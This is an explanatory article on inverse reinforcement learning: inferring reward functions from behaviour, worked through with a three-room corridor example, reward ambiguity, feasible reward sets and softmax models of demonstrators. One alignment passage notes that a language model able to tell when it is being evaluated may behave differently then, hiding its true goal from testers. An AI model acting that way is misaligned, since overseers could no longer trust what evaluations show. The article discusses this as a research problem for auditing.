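# Inferring goals from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

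## Background: rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent, such as a driver, a doctor, an animal or a computer program, wants from what it does. It represents those wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each state the agent can be in, or to each state and action together, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. The method is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer writes the reward function first, and a program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

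*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples of people who have a log of decisions and want to infer the reward behind them, which the log doesn't contain. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers and wants to know the preferences behind their choices. A health researcher has physicians' treatment decisions and wants to know how the physicians weigh risk against benefit. An engineer has recordings of expert helicopter pilots.

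The demonstrator is whoever or whatever produced such a log. Much of the literature uses the term "expert" instead, which assumes a level of skill that many demonstrators don't have.

### The forward problem

Inferring what a demonstrator wants requires a model of the world it acts in. Nearly all the work uses a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the situations that can arise, and the actions are what the agent can do in them. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The fourth part is the reward function, r. The fifth is the discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. Discounting represents impatience and keeps the sum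 of rewards finite when the agent goes on acting forever.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

V(s) = expected total of r(first state) + γ r(second state) + γ² r(third state) + …, starting from s.

Some policy makes this total as large as possible in every state, and from here on V means the value under that best policy. The Q-value is the same kind of total for a single choice. It is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now, whether or not a is a good idea, and acts as well as possible afterwards:

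Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state), and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions.

Together these two lines make up Bellman's equation. With finitely many states and actions, it has exactly one solution, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Once the Q-values are known, the optimal policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

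### A corridor with three rooms

Three rooms, A, B and C, stand in a row. In A the agent can stay or go right to B. In B it can go left to A or right to C. C has no way out. Every move succeeds, so the dynamics are deterministic. The reward is 1 for each step the agent spends in C and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9.

It is easiest to work backwards from C. An agent in C collects 1 now and is still in C on the next step, so V(C) = 1 + 0.9 × V(C), which gives V(C) = 10. An agent in B collects nothing now, but by going right it reaches C one step later, and that is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going left can't beat this, because the only way from A to any reward leads back through B. So V(B) = 9, and by the same reasoning V(A) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The full set of Q-values is short:

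| Room | Action | Next room | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 |
| A | right | B | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| B | left | A | 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 |
| B | right | C | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| C | none | C | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

The optimal policy is to go right in both A and B. Mistakes have a fairly small effect on the return. Staying in A for one step lowers it by 0.81, a tenth of A's value, because it delays all later rewards by one step. Going left in B wastes two steps and lowers the return by 1.71.

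Bigger problems are too hard to work backwards by eye, so a computer usually solves them by repetition. It starts with a guess of 0 for the value of every state, uses Bellman's equation to get a better guess, and repeats. In the corridor, the guesses for A, B and C are (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0.9, 1.9), then (0.81, 1.71, 2.71), and they approach (8.1, 9, 10). Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, which is 0.9 here, so progress can be slow when γ is close to 1. Speed matters for the inverse problem because most methods have to solve the forward problem again for every reward function they try.

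### Turning the problem round

In the inverse problem, the reward is hidden. An observer who has the floor plan, knows that γ = 0.9, and sees the demonstrator go right in A and right in B has to infer what the demonstrator wants.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the reward that best explains a demonstrator's behaviour, given a Markov decision process without its reward function and either the demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories. The complete policy is often unavailable. With only recordings, the observer must first estimate it, most obviously by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this estimate converges on the true policy if every state keeps recurring, and that counting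 also recovers the dynamics if every action keeps recurring too. These conditions easily fail, as in the corridor. One walk from A to C contains only two choices, after which the demonstrator stays in C. A demonstrator that always goes right also never reveals what lies behind the door on the left, so the observer must learn that from the floor plan.

The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always picks the best action. This model is brittle because a single step left in B rules out the reward function that gives 1 in C, no matter how many times the demonstrator has gone right before. Because people in the same recorded situation make different choices, as Rawat and Rust note, most current methods use softmax choice, under which better actions are more likely but no action is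 impossible.

Even with a perfect behavioural model and unlimited data, an observer cannot uniquely determine the reward function, because many different reward functions lead to the same policy. How much this matters depends on what the observer will use the reward function for.

### Where the question came from

Control engineers studied the inverse problem decades before computer scientists did. In optimal control theory, they started with a performance index, a formula that scores how well a system such as an aircraft is being steered, and derived the best way to steer it. The weak point was the choice of index. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, describes designers who tried one index after another until the resulting behaviour looked good to them. If the engineer's judgment was the real standard, it made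 sense to start from a control law and look for the index under which it was optimal.

Kalaba and Bellman (1963) took up a problem of this kind in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, but the usual starting point is Rudolf Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, published a year later. Kalman asked which performance indices a given control law optimizes. He considered only linear systems with a single control variable and indices made of squared terms, and found that a control law is optimal for some such index exactly when its feedback makes the system less sensitive to variations in its components.

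Obermayer and Muckler then asked the question about people. Engineers of the time often said that a trained human operator behaves optimally, but could not say by what criterion. Obermayer and Muckler took published mathematical models of people doing steering tasks and computed the index that each model would optimise. The results were inconclusive, and some of the models did not fit the theory at all. Their more lasting contribution was to warn that any control system, even an unstable one, counts as optimal if the choice of index is free, and that the exercise therefore means something only if the analyst first restricts which indices are allowed.

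Economists also study this problem and call it structural estimation, which Rawat and Rust trace back to work in the 1940s at the Cowles Foundation, an economic research institute. Economists use structural models to try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind people's choices, whereas a "reduced-form" model only summarises the choices. In 1976 Robert Lucas gave the best-known argument for making this extra effort. People adjust their decision rules when the government changes its policy, so a pattern fitted to past behaviour may no longer hold once someone relies on it to choose a new policy. In 1987 Rust extended the standard economic model of one-off choices to choices made over time. Kang proves that, given matching conventions, the resulting model is the same as the one behind much of modern inverse reinforcement learning, although the two fields developed it under different names.

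The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem to artificial intelligence in 1998, partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms. It described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and gave three methods for choosing one of them. Two of the methods need the whole policy, and the third works from recorded trajectories.

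### Copying behaviour and reading goals

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from someone who has it. The other was finding out what reward a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising. These uses require very different standards for judging the inferred reward, though later work often conflates them.

An apprentice only has to behave well, so it may not need a reward at all. Behavioural cloning trains a program to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without inferring a reward. The argument for inferring one is that a reward is compact and carries over to new conditions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Slippery floors in the corridor could make a memorised sequence of moves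 fail, but they would not change which room the demonstrator wants to be in.

The reward an apprentice learns doesn't have to match the demonstrator's. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm finds a policy that scores close to the demonstrator on that true reward, even though it may never find the weights. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Users get better routes whether or not those parameters describe what drivers care about.

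Someone who wants to know the demonstrator's goals has to worry more about inferring the wrong reward. Suppose the observer of the corridor decides, wrongly, that the demonstrator gets 2 for each step in B and 1 for each step in C. Under this reward, B is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and A is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. Going right is still the best choice in both rooms (in B it beats going left by 11 to 10.91), so the wrong reward still reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Then a builder opens a door from A straight into C. The demonstrator takes it, because the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the old route only 8.1. Under the observer's reward, the old route is still better, by 9.9 to 9, so the observer predicts the wrong move. An apprentice trained on that reward would make the same mistake, so an imitator can safely ignore the difference between the two rewards only while the environment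 stays the same.

In Cao and colleagues' version of Lucas's argument, any reward that fits the observed behaviour is enough to imitate an agent in its present environment, but predicting its behaviour in a changed one may require the specific reward it faces. Economists mostly want to predict behaviour in changed environments. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and so has little data on what Danes would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the market would respond to other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

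Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, need the right reward for two reasons. The older reason concerns machines that learn what people want. Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a step towards building them. If such a machine infers a reward that fits the observed behaviour but is wrong, it will act on the mistake exactly where it has no human example to follow.

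The newer reason is that people want to know what goal a machine is pursuing. Training shapes how a language model behaves, but the resulting goals are not explicitly written down. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes treating the model's outputs as demonstrations and inferring a reward from them. The developer has no need to copy the behaviour, since it can already run the model, but it lacks a way to tell whether good behaviour in testing comes from the intended goal or from a different one that leads to the same actions in the tests. The two goals could lead to different actions after release, like the two rewards in the corridor once the new door opens.

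In principle, an observer can identify an agent's reward from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the necessary conditions: the observer sees everything relevant, the agent maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments and watch the agent in them. These conditions are hard to meet even for a simple robot. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) adds that the method needs clean recordings in which someone has already picked out the agent and its actions, and concludes that it can't be a complete alignment strategy. Unlike the demonstrator in the corridor, who walks the same way whether or not anyone is looking, a language model that can tell when it is being evaluated may behave differently then. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language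 Models* (2026) argues that in such cases a finite set of behavioural tests may not be enough to identify the model's goal.

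## Listing the rewards that fit the same behaviour

The easiest demonstrator to interpret is one that always chooses optimally and whose whole policy the observer knows. One way to find the rewards that fit its behaviour is to start with a reward that fits, such as 1 for each step in room C of the corridor, and look for ways to change it without changing the optimal policy.

### Constants and units

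The simplest change is to add the same number to the reward in every room. An extra 5 per step adds 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 + …, or 50 in total, to the return of every policy, so the agent has no reason to choose differently. This works because the demonstrator in the corridor keeps collecting reward forever. If the walk ended on reaching C, a large enough bonus per step would give the demonstrator a reason to delay getting there.

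Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing either. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. (The size of the reward does matter for a softmax demonstrator, which makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

In the extreme case, the reward is the same in every room. The agent then has no reason to prefer one policy over another, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. The hypothesis that the demonstrator has no preferences therefore fits any behaviour in any environment.

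### Potential shaping

A less obvious change can alter which steps look rewarding. We can assign each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to a next state s′. Roughly speaking, the agent gains extra reward for entering a state with high potential and loses it on leaving.

To see why the optimal policy survives, add up the extra reward along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

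[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first of these terms shrinks to zero as n grows. Every path that starts in s₀ therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀), wherever it goes, and the Q-values change in a very simple way:

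new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case. For example, a potential of −50 in every room adds 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 to the reward at every step.

This result is usually credited to *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), although the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace a similar one to Porteus in 1975. The 1999 paper also proved a partial converse. Unless one knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or positive rescaling may change which policy is optimal. The motive was to speed up learning by letting a designer use a potential to give a program hints along the way without teaching it the wrong task. The same theorem implies that an observer, however long they watch an optimal agent, cannot tell whether its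 reward contains such hints.

A shaped reward can look misleading, as it does in the corridor. Let Φ be the value function, which is 8.1 in A, 9 in B and 10 in C.

| Room | Action | Old reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 | −0.81 |
| A | right | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 | 0 |
| B | left | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 | −1.71 |
| B | right | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 | 0 |
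| C | none | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | 0 |

Being in C now earns nothing. The agent gets 0 for its usual action and a penalty for any other, equal to the loss that action caused under the original reward. An observer who inferred this reward would conclude that the agent has no interest in C and wants only to keep its habit. Such a reward exists for any optimal agent, whatever its real goals. Because the penalties come from the old floor plan, the reward can also give wrong predictions after the environment changes.

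### Moving reward between outcomes

Some rewards depend on where a move leads as well as on the state and the action, which matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the floor in A is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right reaches B with probability 0.8 and slides back into A with probability 0.2. A demonstrator that gets 1 for arriving in B and −4 for sliding back expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 from the attempt. A demonstrator that gets 0 for either outcome also expects 0. The two have the same Q-values and will always make the same choices on this floor, although only the first is penalised for slipping.

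*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. It includes changing the reward for impossible moves. The corridor has no direct move from A to C, so setting the reward for that move to a million would not affect behaviour. This source of ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the state and action.

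Skalse and colleagues also worked out the full set of rewards that share the same optimal actions, which is larger than the set these changes produce. Each reward in the full set can be built by first choosing any value for each state. Each optimal action then gets the reward that makes Bellman's equation hold with those values, and every other action gets any reward smaller than the one that would make it equally good. If the chosen values in the corridor are all 0, for example, going right must earn 0, while turning back from B can earn −1.71, −0.001 or −1,000. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour can therefore tell that turning back is a mistake, but not how bad it is.

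### Ng and Russell's condition

The shaped reward treats the two actions in A differently, so an observer can exclude it by assuming that rewards depend on the state alone. Ng and Russell made that assumption in 2000, and it leads to a short test for whether a reward fits. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the test from Bellman's equation in a few lines. The agent collects the same reward in its current state whatever it does next, so one action can be better than another only because of the value of the state it leads to. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it chooses leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would.

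Here the values are those of an agent that follows the observed policy from then on. They are weighted sums of the rewards, which makes the test a list of linear inequalities. In matrix form it requires, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed policy, and P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of values.

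The corridor is small enough to do this by hand. Call the rewards in the three rooms a, b and c. An agent that always goes right has these values:

- V(C) = 10c
- V(B) = b + 9c
- V(A) = a + 0.9b + 8.1c

In A, going right leads to B and staying leads to A, so the test requires V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to **0.1b + 0.9c ≥ a**. In B, going right leads to C and going left leads to A, so the test requires V(C) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to **1.9c ≥ a + 0.9b**. Going right in both rooms is optimal exactly when both inequalities hold.

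The original reward, written (0, 0, 1) for its values in A, B and C, passes and describes a demonstrator that wants C. The reward (−1, 0, 0) also passes, but it describes a demonstrator that dislikes A and has no interest in C. This demonstrator leaves A at once, and it moves from B to C because that is the only move that keeps it out of A. The reward (0, 0, 0), which describes a demonstrator that wants nothing, passes because both sides of each inequality are equal.

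The test excludes some goals. A demonstrator that only wanted A would stay there, and one that only wanted B would go back and forth between B and A, since it cannot stay in B. But a wide range of rewards passes. If the reward is 0 in A and 1 in C, the reward in B can be anything from −9 to about 2.1, so the demonstrator might dislike B nine times as much as it likes C and still walk through it. Values of a, b and c drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero would pass both tests about 41 percent of the time.

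Whether (0, 0, 0) belongs in the set depends on how the observer assumes the agent chooses between equally good actions. An agent that wants nothing may go right every time, so Ng and Russell's test accepts (0, 0, 0). Skalse and colleagues assume instead that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Under that assumption, an agent that wanted nothing would sometimes turn back, so one that never does must want something. The observer can seldom check which assumption is correct.

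More rewards fit the behaviour when the observer knows only part of the policy. Suppose the observer has only seen the demonstrator start in B and walk to C. Then the reward could be 0.95 in A and 1 in C. With these rewards, the demonstrator would stay in A if it started there, but from B it prefers to go to C.

Two rewards can have the same best policy and still rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank every policy in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other through shaping, positive rescaling and redistribution. "Wants C" and "dislikes A" can't be converted into each other this way. Under "wants C", an agent that sits in A forever and one that starts in A and paces between A and B both get 0. Under "dislikes A", the first gets −10 and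 the second gets about −5.3. This difference matters to anyone who plans to use the inferred reward to choose between imperfect policies, but an optimal demonstrator's behaviour never reveals it.

### Ambiguity that new experiments can remove

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity in state-only rewards into two parts. One, representational ambiguity, covers constant rewards, which fit any behaviour, as well as shifts and changes of unit. They argue that shifts and changes of unit are superficial because they leave the optimal behaviour the same in every possible environment, so the rewards describe the same preferences. To remove these duplicates, one can subtract the smallest reward from every state's reward and divide by the range. "Dislikes A" then becomes (0, 1, 1), which describes the same preference as an equal liking for B and C.

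Amin and Singh give a reason to set constant rewards aside, even though they reflect a real difference in motive. An agent with a constant reward wants nothing, so it can act exactly like one that wants C, and any method guaranteed to recognise the first agent would misjudge the second. They count a method as successful if it finds the right reward, up to shift and scale, for every demonstrator that wants something, whatever it answers for one that wants nothing.

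The remaining kind, experimental ambiguity, is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer has seen but would lead to different behaviour in another. "Wants C" and "dislikes A" are an example, and the observer can distinguish them by watching the demonstrator somewhere else. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through it when that doesn't make its route longer. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows that it values both and roughly how much.

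In the corridor, adding a door from A straight to C narrows the list of rewards a little. A demonstrator that takes the door must like C at least as much as B, which excludes the reward of 2 in B and 1 in C that fitted the old floor plan. The share of random rewards that fit falls from 41 to 32 percent. "Dislikes A" still fits, because both the door and the old route lead out of A. To exclude it, an experimenter could rebuild B so that the demonstrator must either stay there for good or press a button that sends it to A or C for good, with equal probability. A demonstrator that wants C presses the button, and one that dislikes A stays in B. If the demonstrator presses it, the share falls to 24 percent.

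Amin and Singh turned this kind of lottery into a general procedure for an experimenter who can build any environment out of a fixed set of states. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay or switch. Each round halves the number of candidates for the agent's favourite state, and the same method finds its least favourite. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a lottery over the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The experimenter can do this for all the remaining states at once. With 1,000 states, it takes about 10 rounds to find the best, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to place the rest to within a hundredth of the range between them.

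Real experimenters have much less freedom, and real demonstrators aren't perfectly consistent. Amin and Singh ran a more realistic test in a simulated 10-by-10 maze, where the experimenter could add and remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many set-ups they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square. They did better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many as possible of the rewards that still fit the behaviour. The approach suits a psychologist with a mouse, or anyone studying a program that they can run in environments of their choice, but not an economist who has only last year's data.

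### Tie-breaking rules

Someone who has only one environment and needs one answer must choose among the rewards that fit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed what its abstract calls "natural heuristics" for this choice. One is to prefer the reward with the largest margin, which is the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best action, summed over all states. The idea is that a good explanation should make the observed behaviour clearly best, not just tied for best. The other is to prefer small rewards by subtracting a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute sizes. As The Gradient explains, this tends to leave only a few states with any reward, which gives a simpler account of what the demonstrator wants.

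The margin and the penalty can both be written in linear form, like the test, so the whole task becomes a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently even when it is large. The rewards must also have a limit, because otherwise the computer could keep increasing the margin by multiplying all the rewards by larger and larger numbers (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

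In the corridor, it's possible to see exactly what these rules do. Measure the margin as the value of the room the demonstrator enters minus the value of the room it could have entered instead. The margins in A and B add up to 2.8c − 2a − 0.8b. The programme makes this as large as it can, minus the penalty, and the answer depends on the settings:

| Rewards allowed | Penalty λ | Reward chosen for A, B, C | Apparent goal |
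|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | (−1, −1, 1) | wants C |
| −1 to 1 | 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | wants C, dislikes A |
| −1 to 1 | 2.5 | (0, 0, 1) | wants C |
| −1 to 1 | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | wants nothing |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | dislikes A |

The demonstrator does the same thing in every row. Changing only the analyst's settings is enough to produce each of the three rival explanations. As long as the allowed rewards run from −1 to 1, no penalty makes the programme return "dislikes A", so it will always mislabel a demonstrator that has that goal.

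These rules are therefore preferences about explanations, and they provide no evidence that the demonstrator has the reward they select. Amin and Singh call the choice heuristic for the same reason. Preferring simplicity may still be sensible, since scientists in other fields often favour simple hypotheses too. But an observer who relies on this preference is assuming something about what demonstrators tend to want, and it would be better to make that assumption explicit, as a prior does.

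### Keeping the whole set

The observer can also work with all the rewards that fit the behaviour, which the recent literature calls the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. If the same action is best under every reward in the set, the observer can rely on that action without knowing which reward is the true one.

The sets described so far have the drawback of assuming a perfect demonstrator. A demonstrator that waits in A for one step and then walks to C earns 7.29 under "wants C", when 8.1 was possible, so a strict test excludes that reward. If the observer knows that the demonstrator loses at most 0.81 compared with the best policy, "wants C" stays in the set. The observer can still exclude "only wants A", because under that reward the demonstrator earned only 1.9 and would have earned 10 by staying in A.

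*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) added demonstrators of this kind, with known limits on their losses, to an optimal one. The extra demonstrators can shrink the feasible set considerably, but the problem then takes more data to solve than with a single expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) showed that the optimal demonstrator isn't needed. They write the limit on each demonstrator's loss as a linear constraint and keep the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it is certain to shrink the set if the new demonstrator's limit is tight enough and it spends enough of its time on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator had tried.

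A limit on losses is meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. If the demonstrator loses 1 for each step in A, it loses 0.9 by waiting there, which is over the limit of 0.81. If it loses only 0.5 for each step, the loss from waiting is well within the limit. Kim and colleagues therefore consider only rewards that are never negative and that add up to 1 over all states and actions.

Their main result is that a group of mediocre demonstrators can sometimes reveal as much as an expert. This can happen when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. It can also happen when none of them is close to optimal, as long as their mistakes differ enough that each wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit.

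Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulation on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward, so 0 is perfect. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method, which fits a single reward to all the pooled demonstrations, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. It learned mainly from what the demonstrators did most often, and most of them ignored most of the portals.

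Kim and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic tasks with five tools, from demonstrators that could each use only one tool correctly. The trained model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, worse than guessing.

These scores also depend on how Kim and colleagues choose one reward from the feasible set to test. They need a rule for this because a constant reward satisfies every limit and so is always in the set. Their rule picks the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a baseline policy by the most. The baseline is a policy that the analyst believes to be much worse, such as acting at random or, for a language model, the model before training. This rule resembles the largest-margin rule of 2000, but the baseline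 adds some information if the analyst is right about it.

The method also depends on knowing how large each demonstrator's losses might be. The set of rewards stays large if the limit on losses is too loose, and it can exclude the true reward if the limit is too strict. When the right limit is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while checking how good the results are. That may work when there is a task to score the results on, but an observer who only wants to know the demonstrator's goals has no such score and must set the limit using other knowledge of how the demonstrator makes mistakes.

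## Modelling the demonstrator's errors with a rationality parameter

A limit on losses treats every mistake within the limit alike, regardless of how often the demonstrator makes it. Most current methods also assume that mistakes that cause larger losses are rarer than those that cause smaller ones. Under that assumption, we can learn a good deal about what the demonstrator wants from the mistakes.

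### Softmax choice

The usual way to express the assumption is softmax choice, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its Q-value):

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) ÷ [sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over every available action b].

β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the probability that the demonstrator chooses the best action approaches 1. These probabilities depend only on β and the gaps between Q-values. With two actions, the odds on the better one are exp(β × gap) to 1. If a demonstrator in the corridor wants C, the gap is 0.81 in A and 1.71 in B, so at β = 1 it goes right with probability 0.69 in A and 0.85 in B.

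A demonstrator that follows this rule with the optimal Q-values is called Boltzmann-rational, because the rule has the same form as Boltzmann's formula for the energies of particles. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the rule because it makes better actions more likely and is easy to work with, but neither reason is evidence that people choose actions this way.

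The rule has older roots in psychology. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom, under which people pick each option in proportion to its desirability. Critics soon noticed that the rule goes wrong when some options are nearly identical. Suppose a person can walk round an obstacle by one route on the left or an equally good one on the right. The model gives each route a probability of one half. Now add two more routes on the right that hardly differ from the first. The model predicts that the person will go left only a quarter of the time, although nothing important has changed. In an online study, Bobu and colleagues found that a model in which similar routes share their weight came closer to how people split between left and right. The predictions of plain softmax choice therefore depend on how the analyst lists the options.

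### Two softmax models

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but it values each action using optimal Q-values, which assume that all its later choices will be perfect. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. Someone who knows that they sometimes miss connections may sensibly take the direct train.

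The maximum causal entropy model allows for this. Its demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to 1/β times the entropy of its choice in each state. (Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions.) The result is again a softmax, but with "soft" Q-values, which use a different value for the next state:

V(s) = (1/β) × log[sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over every available action b].

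With two actions, this value is close to the larger Q-value when one action is much better, and exceeds it by about 0.69/β when the two are equally good. The demonstrator therefore tends to favour states where a mistake reduces the return only slightly.

The two models can give very different predictions. At β = 1, a maximum causal entropy demonstrator that wants C goes right with probability 0.59 in A and 0.73 in B, compared with 0.69 and 0.85 for a Boltzmann-rational one. At β = 0.5, it turns back from B 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the Boltzmann-rational one. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator may therefore favour a worse action, which a Boltzmann-rational one never does. This happens here because C offers no choice, so the bonus stops there. If C had two buttons that both did nothing, the same demonstrator would go right from B 81 percent of the time.

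Economists arrive at the same model without the artificial-looking bonus. In their version, as Kang shows, the demonstrator always picks the most appealing action, and each action's appeal includes a random amount that changes at every step and that the observer can't see. For example, someone who turns back from B may have remembered an umbrella. The demonstrator hesitates to walk into C because doing so means giving up the chance to act on such whims. The observer can't tell the two versions apart with any amount of data, so a choice that the observer counts as a mistake may have been right for reasons outside the model.

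The literature uses several symbols for the same quantity, and sometimes the same symbol for different ones:

| Source | Symbol | In terms of β here |
|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir | α, confidence in the expert | α = β |
| Cao and colleagues | λ, weight on the entropy bonus | λ = 1/β |
| Skalse and Abate, Boltzmann model | β | the same |
| Skalse and Abate, entropy model | α, weight on the entropy bonus | α = 1/β |
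| Kang | λ, fixed at 1 | β = 1 (Kang's own β is the discount factor) |

### What mistakes reveal

A demonstrator that wants C and one that dislikes A walk through the corridor in the same way if they are optimal, but make mistakes at different rates if they are not. For the demonstrator that dislikes A, with a reward of −1 there and 0 elsewhere, a mistake in either room means one more step in A, which lowers its return by 0.9. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational version of this demonstrator goes right with probability 0.71 in both rooms. One that wants C makes fewer mistakes in B, where turning back wastes two steps. In 100 choices in B, the observer can expect the demonstrator that wants C to turn back about 15 times and the one that dislikes A about 29 times.

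How quickly the observer can tell the goals apart depends on β. The next table gives roughly how many choices in B an observer who knows β must see before the evidence favours the right goal by 20 to 1, if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and wants C.

| β | Turns back if it wants C | Turns back if it dislikes A | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 48% | 3,700 |
| 1 | 15% | 29% | 59 |
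| 2 | 3% | 14% | 43 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 300 |
| 10 | almost never | 0.01% | 24,000 |

The most informative demonstrator for this question makes occasional mistakes. A very careless demonstrator reveals little because it chooses almost at random, regardless of what it wants, and so does a very careful one, because it hardly ever errs.

With enough data the observer can do more than compare two goals. If the reward depends on the room alone, both actions in a room collect the same reward now, so the logarithm of the odds on going right equals 0.9β times the difference in value between the two rooms the demonstrator could enter. Write x for V(B) − V(A) and y for V(C) − V(A). A reward is only ever known up to a constant, so set the reward in A to 0. Solving the equations for the values then gives

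reward in B = 1.9x − 0.9y, and reward in C = 0.9x + 0.1y.

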